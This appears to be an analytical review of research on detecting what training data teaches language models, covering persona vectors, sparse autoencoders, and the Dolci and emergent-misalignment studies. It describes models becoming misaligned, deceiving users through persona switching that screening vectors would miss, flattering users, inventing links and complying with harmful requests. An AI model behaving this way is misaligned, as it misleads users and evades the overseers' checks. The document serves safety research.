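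Many other traits were already strong in both models without steering, including empathy and all nine agent traits, one of which was "ethical". The danger with these is that training weakens them, so a developer would have to look for strongly negative scores on good traits as well as high scores on bad ones.

Zeng and colleagues put the computing time for a full steering sweep, in which they tried each vector at five layers and six strengths, at around 10 GPU-hours per trait. At that rate, 240 traits would take 2,400 GPU-hours. Extracting the vectors doesn't require a sweep, so it takes less computing time than this total suggests. However, a developer who skips steering altogether has less reason to believe that a vector represents the trait it is named after.

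### Whether all behaviour belongs to a persona

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect a list to work. It proposes that a language model first learns to simulate many characters from its training text, and that later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. Each example in that later training is then evidence about what the Assistant is like. Someone who slips security flaws into code without being asked is probably malicious or careless, so training on such answers makes the Assistant more so. Similarly, someone who uses outdated bird names probably lives in the nineteenth century.

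If this account is right, dangerous behaviour should come from traits that people recognise, such as ambition, paranoia or resentment. The model should also represent these traits in the Assistant much as it does in other characters. Marks and colleagues conclude that monitoring a list of traits chosen by researchers may be productive. Anthropic already does this when it audits models before release.

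They are unsure, however, how much of a model's behaviour the account explains, and they describe a range of views:

- On the "operating system" view, the network only runs the simulation, and any goals belong to the characters in it.
- On the "shoggoth" view, named after a fictional alien creature, the network has goals of its own and plays the Assistant as a mask.
- On the "router" view, training builds a simple mechanism for choosing which character to play, and its choices can serve a goal that none of the characters has.

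The third possibility poses a problem for screening. Marks and colleagues imagine a model that can play Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Its developers train it to deny knowing what happened at the 2024 Olympics. The model might learn to play an Alice who lies, or it might switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. Bob doesn't know what happened, so the system deceives the user although no character is lying. Data that teaches this switch could score low on a dishonesty vector, because the vector is built from the activations of a model playing a liar.

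The evidence does not settle the dispute. In one experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued a user's message in which a coin flip would decide between a task the model prefers and a request for help with mass poisoning. It gave an 88% probability to the outcome that led to the preferred task and 1% to the other. Across many variants of the test, the same model before post-training gave the two outcomes about equal probability. The Assistant's preferences had thus affected text in the user's message. Supporters of the shoggoth view can say that the network itself has acquired preferences, while supporters of the operating system view can say that the Assistant's traits have spread to other characters.

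Even if all behaviour did belong to some persona, a list of traits could still be incomplete. The persona account explains why training on bird names produced a nineteenth-century character, but only after the fact. A list of ambition, paranoia and resentment would not have included that character. The account narrows the search to characters that people could recognise, but a developer still has to think of the right one.

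### When detection does not allow removal

If the list does catch a trait, the developer still has to remove the data responsible, and overlap can make that harder. Filtering worked well for Rosser and Lee when they had mixed in the bad data themselves, but on ordinary fine-tuning data for the open model OLMo 3, it mostly did no better than removing data at random, except for refusal.

Three results suggest why. Only about 0.2% of the documents combined the word "valid" with words such as "feelings" or "concern", yet removing 10% of the data did not make the model tell users less often that their feelings were valid. Stripping bold formatting from the documents did not reduce the model's use of bold. Training on coding problems alone brought out every behaviour except refusal, at least to some degree.

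These results fit Rosser and Lee's suspicion that such habits come bundled in an assistant persona. If they do, one vector can reveal several of them, as the reply requires. But data that scores low on a trait may still bring out the whole bundle, in which case deleting the high-scoring data achieves little. Refusal, however, returned when the researchers supplemented the coding problems with the documents ranked highest for refusal, so at least some traits do depend on examples that a developer can find and remove. Most of the behaviours they studied were harmless and probably present before fine-tuning, and a harmful trait that is new to the model may be more like refusal.

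## The second reply: find what the data teaches without a list

Someone has to write the list of traits, however long it is, so the second reply is to take the candidates from the model instead. Researchers run the training data through the model, break the activations into many components without specifying any of them in advance, and check which ones training would strengthen. They try to name a component only after the search has found it.

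### Sparse autoencoders

The usual tool for this is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network trained on a language model's activations. Its encoder turns an activation x into a much longer list of numbers z, and its decoder tries to rebuild x from z. In one common version, training minimises

‖x̂ − x‖² + λ‖z‖₁

where x̂ is the rebuilt activation. The first term measures the rebuilding error, and the second penalises entries of z that are not zero. Other versions simply keep the largest few entries. One of the autoencoders used in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* turns each activation of Llama-3.1-8B, about 4,000 numbers, into about 131,000 numbers, of which only 64 or so are active at a time.

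Sparsity helps because any one sentence contains only a few of the vast number of concepts in a large body of text. An autoencoder that can use only a few entries at a time tends to give each entry, or feature, a single meaning, such as "Arabic text". Training doesn't label the features, so researchers show a language model some texts that activate a feature strongly and some that don't, and ask what the first group has in common.

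Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that SAEs are better suited to discovering unknown concepts than to working with known ones. They cite an evaluation on 113 classification tasks in which classifiers built on SAE features did no better than those built on the model's ordinary activations. One likely reason is that the SAE loses some information when it rebuilds an activation. A developer worried about sycophancy therefore has little reason to replace a persona vector with an SAE. An SAE is attractive because it supplies a catalogue of concepts, including some the developer had not considered.

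### Comparing preferred and rejected responses

Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, used such a catalogue to examine preference data, which consists of pairs of responses to the same prompt, with one marked as better. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a common way to train on these pairs, makes the preferred response more probable relative to the rejected one. The model may therefore learn anything that distinguishes the two, whether or not the people who built the dataset meant to reward it.

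The researchers, from the AI interpretability company Goodfire, proceeded as follows:

1. They ran an SAE on both responses in each pair and recorded which features were active.
2. They grouped features that tend to be active together, because a large SAE often splits one concept into many narrow features.
3. They grouped the pairs by the concepts in their responses, ignoring which of the two responses contained them.
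4. For each group of features and each group of pairs, they measured whether the features appeared more in the preferred responses or in the rejected ones.
5. They kept the differences that had the same sign in two separate halves of the data.

In the fourth step, a feature counts as +1 if it is active only in the preferred response, −1 if it is active only in the rejected one, and 0 otherwise. The score u for a pair is the average of these values over the features in the group. Suppose a group has four features connected with refusing, and the rejected response activates three of them while the preferred response activates none. Then u is −3/4. If u averages −0.4 for pairs about dangerous requests and −0.1 for all other pairs, the difference is −0.3, and the method predicts that DPO will make the model refuse dangerous requests less often.

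Subtracting the average for the other pairs corrects for length, because preferred responses are often longer and longer responses activate more features of every kind. Bhalla and colleagues then used Welch's test, a standard comparison of two averages, to check that the difference was larger than chance would produce. The calculation resembles the projection difference, but it uses the rejected response in place of the model's own and covers every group of features in the catalogue instead of one chosen vector.

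A second version of the pipeline first groups similar prompts, then looks for features that distinguish preferred from rejected responses within each group. It can pick up very narrow lessons because a group often contains only about 0.1% of the data.

### What the Dolci dataset teaches

The main test used Dolci, the open preference dataset behind the OLMo models, which has about 260,000 pairs. Bhalla and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on it with DPO, then compared the features in the model's responses before and after training. The predictions from the dataset-wide version accounted for about 90% of the variation in the actual changes (R² = 0.9), compared with about 58% for the version that starts from prompts (R² = 0.58).

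Goodfire's announcement of the work, *Predictive Data Debugging*, gives only the higher figure, but the most surprising findings came from the prompt-based version, whose predictions were less accurate. Both figures also compare predictions and measurements that are made in SAE features. If training changed the model in a way that no SAE feature represents, the change would appear in neither, and R² would not fall.

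The findings are the best evidence that a search can work without a list, because they include behavior that a developer would be unlikely to build a vector for in advance. One group of pairs contained fan fiction in which characters relaxing in a pond pass gas and the smell kills the fish. The preferred response described the scene in detail, and the rejected one was a polite refusal. After DPO, the model wrote such stories enthusiastically.

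Other findings were closer to traits already on a list. DPO taught the model to add many more links to outside resources when prompts touched on sensitive topics, and almost all of the links were invented. It also taught the model to praise users who asked nonsensical physics questions. Hallucination and sycophancy were both among the original persona vectors, so projection difference might have flagged some of these pairs too. The search also identified the kinds of prompts that led to these behaviors. Goodfire's general tests of sycophancy had shown almost no change after DPO, because the flattery was confined to a kind of question that the tests did not include.

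The dataset-wide version also found pairs that rewarded complying with unsafe requests, often ones presented as fiction. Standard safety benchmarks confirmed that DPO on Dolci made the model more likely to comply. Goodfire concedes that developers would probably have tested for this anyway.

### Planted goblins and incomplete repairs

To check their methods against a known answer, the researchers planted traits in the data. In one case they rewrote responses for 5% of the prompts to mention goblins, and the trained model then mentioned goblins in about half its responses. Four interventions greatly reduced these mentions. Goodfire presents this as proof that it can both find and fix a fault, but the test supports the fixing more than the finding. According to Bhalla and colleagues, the direction used to detect and suppress goblins came from a separate set of responses written with and without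 the trait. This is close to how a persona vector is made, and it requires already knowing about the goblins.

Repairs worked less well on the behaviours the search found by itself. The researchers tried to remove four of the prompt-specific ones: the fan fiction, the physics flattery, the invented links and a tendency to recognise which benchmark a question came from. The best intervention reduced them on average, but only the fall in invented links was statistically significant, and these were still more common than before DPO. The fan fiction persisted after the team filtered out matching examples, perhaps because of a larger group of similar stories they found in the data from an earlier stage of training.

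Compliance with harmful requests was easier to correct. The team used reward shaping, subtracting a multiple of the unwanted concept's score from the reward during training. In models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, this fairly consistently increased refusals of harmful requests without a matching rise in refusals of harmless ones. Bhalla and colleagues suggest that the narrow behaviours are hard to remove because each combines several concepts. Flattery about physics, for example, shares features with politeness and ordinary talk about physics.

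Goodfire has a commercial interest in these results because it is building the techniques into Silico, which Goodfire's *Build AI models the way you write software* advertises as a platform for understanding and debugging models. The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico* gives the enterprise price as $1,000 per user per month. Dolci is public, so other researchers can check the findings, and a replication by a team without a product to sell would strengthen them.

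### Searching from an example or a description

A developer can take a middle course between a full list of traits and no list by starting from a behaviour that someone has seen but nobody has named. Frank Xiao and Santiago Aranguri (2026) did this in Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, which extends persona vectors to arbitrary behaviours and to DPO. They studied OLMo 2 7B, which began during DPO to comply with certain harmful requests that it had previously refused.

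They collected 150 prompts on which the model's responses before and after DPO differed in this way. For each prompt, they ran both responses through the earlier model and subtracted the average activation for the old response from that for the new one. They averaged these differences to get a vector for the behaviour. They then computed the difference in activation between the preferred and rejected responses in each of the 378,000 training pairs, and ranked the pairs by how closely its direction matched the vector's.

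Removing the top 30,000 pairs, about 8% of the data, and retraining reduced the behaviour by 63%. Swapping the labels on those pairs instead, so that the model learned to favour the refusals, reduced it by 78% but slightly lowered mathematics scores. Ranking the data cost about $30 in computing time, compared with $500 for an LLM judge that was less effective when the same number of pairs was removed. These results are stronger than those of most attempts to filter ordinary data. But the vector comes from the responses of a model that has already learned the behaviour, so the method finds the source of a fault that is already known.

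Xiao and Aranguri also tried a version without a target. They took random user prompts and random training pairs, computed how closely each change in the model's responses matched each pair, and clustered the results. One cluster contained longer greetings, another contained formatting changes, and two contained harmful requests that the model had begun to accept. They do not claim that clustering alone would have led them to the specific behaviour they studied, and this version also needs the model from after training.

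SURF, a search tool from *Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi et al., 2026), starts from a written description of a failure, such as wrongly contradicting the user. A language model writes prompts from random combinations of attributes, a judge scores the tested model's responses for the failure, and the next round favours the attributes that scored highest. Because the description can be broad, the search can return cases that nobody foresaw. Murray and colleagues report that when Claude Haiku 4.5 was asked whether 5 + 8 = 13, it answered that this was incorrect and that the correct answer was 13.

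The researchers traced a similar fault in the open model Tülu 3 to about 250 training examples that rejected false claims about inventions. The model had learned to also reject true ones, such as the claim that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod. A few broad descriptions may cover more than a long list of specific traits. But SURF cannot search for a failure that fits none of the descriptions, and it tests a model that has already been trained.

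### Simulating the effect of training

A developer could try to predict the effect of training data by imitating that effect before training. In *From Data to Behavior*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) ran each training example through a model and averaged the activations at the last token. They then added a multiple of this average to the model's activations while it answered test questions. Calculating the average doesn't require naming a trait, so in principle it could capture an effect that nobody has thought of.

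The datasets were of the kind used to study subliminal learning. The researchers asked Qwen3-14B questions such as which animal was its favourite and counted how often its answers contained the target.

| Target | Before training | Predicted | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panda | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% |
| The UK | 5.4% | 13.0% | 11.2% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% |

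The predictions for pandas and the UK were close. The Reagan prediction had the right direction but missed almost the whole effect, and the New York prediction had the wrong direction. The conditions were also favourable, because the researchers tried a range of injection strengths and used the best result as the prediction. In a test with 64 Reagan examples, the predicted rate fell from 19.6% at a strength of 2 to 10.8% at a strength of 3. A developer who has not yet trained the model cannot know which strength is best.

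The test questions also reintroduce the need to name a target, because someone looking for a preference for pandas has to ask about animals. A developer could instead ask the altered model a wide range of open questions and read the answers for anything odd, but these experiments did not test that. They also scored only whole datasets in which every example carried the bias, so they do not show that the method would work on a mix of biased and unbiased examples.

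### Comparing a model before and after training

Another approach is to train the model and see which SAE features have become more active. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) used this approach in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* to study versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o that had become misaligned after fine-tuning on bad advice about subjects such as health and car maintenance. Their SAE had 2.1 million features, and they took the 1,000 whose activity had increased most on 44 test prompts. They steered the model with each one and kept the ten that affected misalignment most.

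One of the ten was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters, so the researchers named it the "toxic persona" feature. They found it before they had a name for it, as the reply requires. Adding it to the original GPT-4o made the model misaligned, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models suppressed their misalignment. The feature could also give early warning, since it became noticeably more active when only 5% of the fine-tuning data was bad and the models still scored zero on the misalignment test.

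However, the OpenAI team already knew which behaviour they wanted to explain. They had chosen the 44 prompts to bring out misalignment, and they judged each feature by whether steering with it changed the misalignment score. When they ranked features on the fine-tuning data instead of those prompts, the toxic persona feature was still among the top 100. But they say they do not know how the steering step would work without a known behaviour to measure.

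Later work on four open models shows that much sorting remains after the ranking. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues examined the 200 features that had increased most and the 200 that had decreased most after misalignment training. Most had no apparent bearing on alignment and concerned things like conversation structure or particular words. The researchers read the labels and chose about 30 candidates per model, 126 in all. Of these, 25 (20%) induced misalignment when used for steering. The size of a feature's shift did not predict whether steering with it would induce misalignment.

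The human selection helped, because features drawn at random from the same 200 almost never induced misalignment. But the researchers had favoured labels mentioning jailbreaks, deception, toxicity or mockery, which amounts to a short list of bad traits. They describe the selection as expensive and subjective, and acknowledge that it may miss features whose labels sound unrelated to misalignment.

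### Whether naming returns when people read the labels

The objection still applies here. An SAE can produce a feature without anyone naming it, but a person or model still has to label the feature and decide whether it is bad. In the Dolci study, GPT-5-mini wrote the labels and people browsed the examples. If a label is misleading, or a reader does not see why the feature matters, screening misses the trait, just as it would if the trait were left off a list.

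Recognising a problem is easier than foreseeing it. Peng and colleagues make a related point when they define an "unknown" concept as one the researcher cannot specify beforehand, even if it is familiar once revealed. Nobody would have listed dying fish as a trait, but a reader who opens that group of examples can see what the data rewards. The reader also only has to judge a ranked set of candidates, which is much less work than imagining everything that could go wrong.

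Someone who recognizes what the data teaches must still decide whether it is bad. In the fish examples, the rejected response refuses to write a silly story. Goodfire calls the lesson unwelcome, but a developer who dislikes needless refusals might want to keep it. Writing a list requires the same kind of judgement, so this is no reason to prefer lists.

A more serious difficulty is that everything found in Dolci was visible in the preferred responses. Training on outdated bird names gave one model a nineteenth-century persona. An SAE might well return a feature for old bird names from that data, and a reader could label it correctly without foreseeing the persona. The machine learning researchers who read the datasets built by Ye and colleagues had this problem even when they were shown the possible effects. A reader can recognize a trait instead of having to predict it only if the feature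 describes what the model will become, and features computed from the data before training may describe only what the data contains.

The toxic persona feature described what the model had become, even though the training data covered topics like car maintenance. But the researchers found it by training the model first, which is what screening is meant to avoid. A trial run on a small sample of the data might be a reasonable compromise, since the fine-tuning datasets in that study had only 6,000 examples each. Even then, an SAE trained beforehand can show only which of its existing features have become more or less active. If fine-tuning creates a new feature, the SAE may have nothing that matches it.
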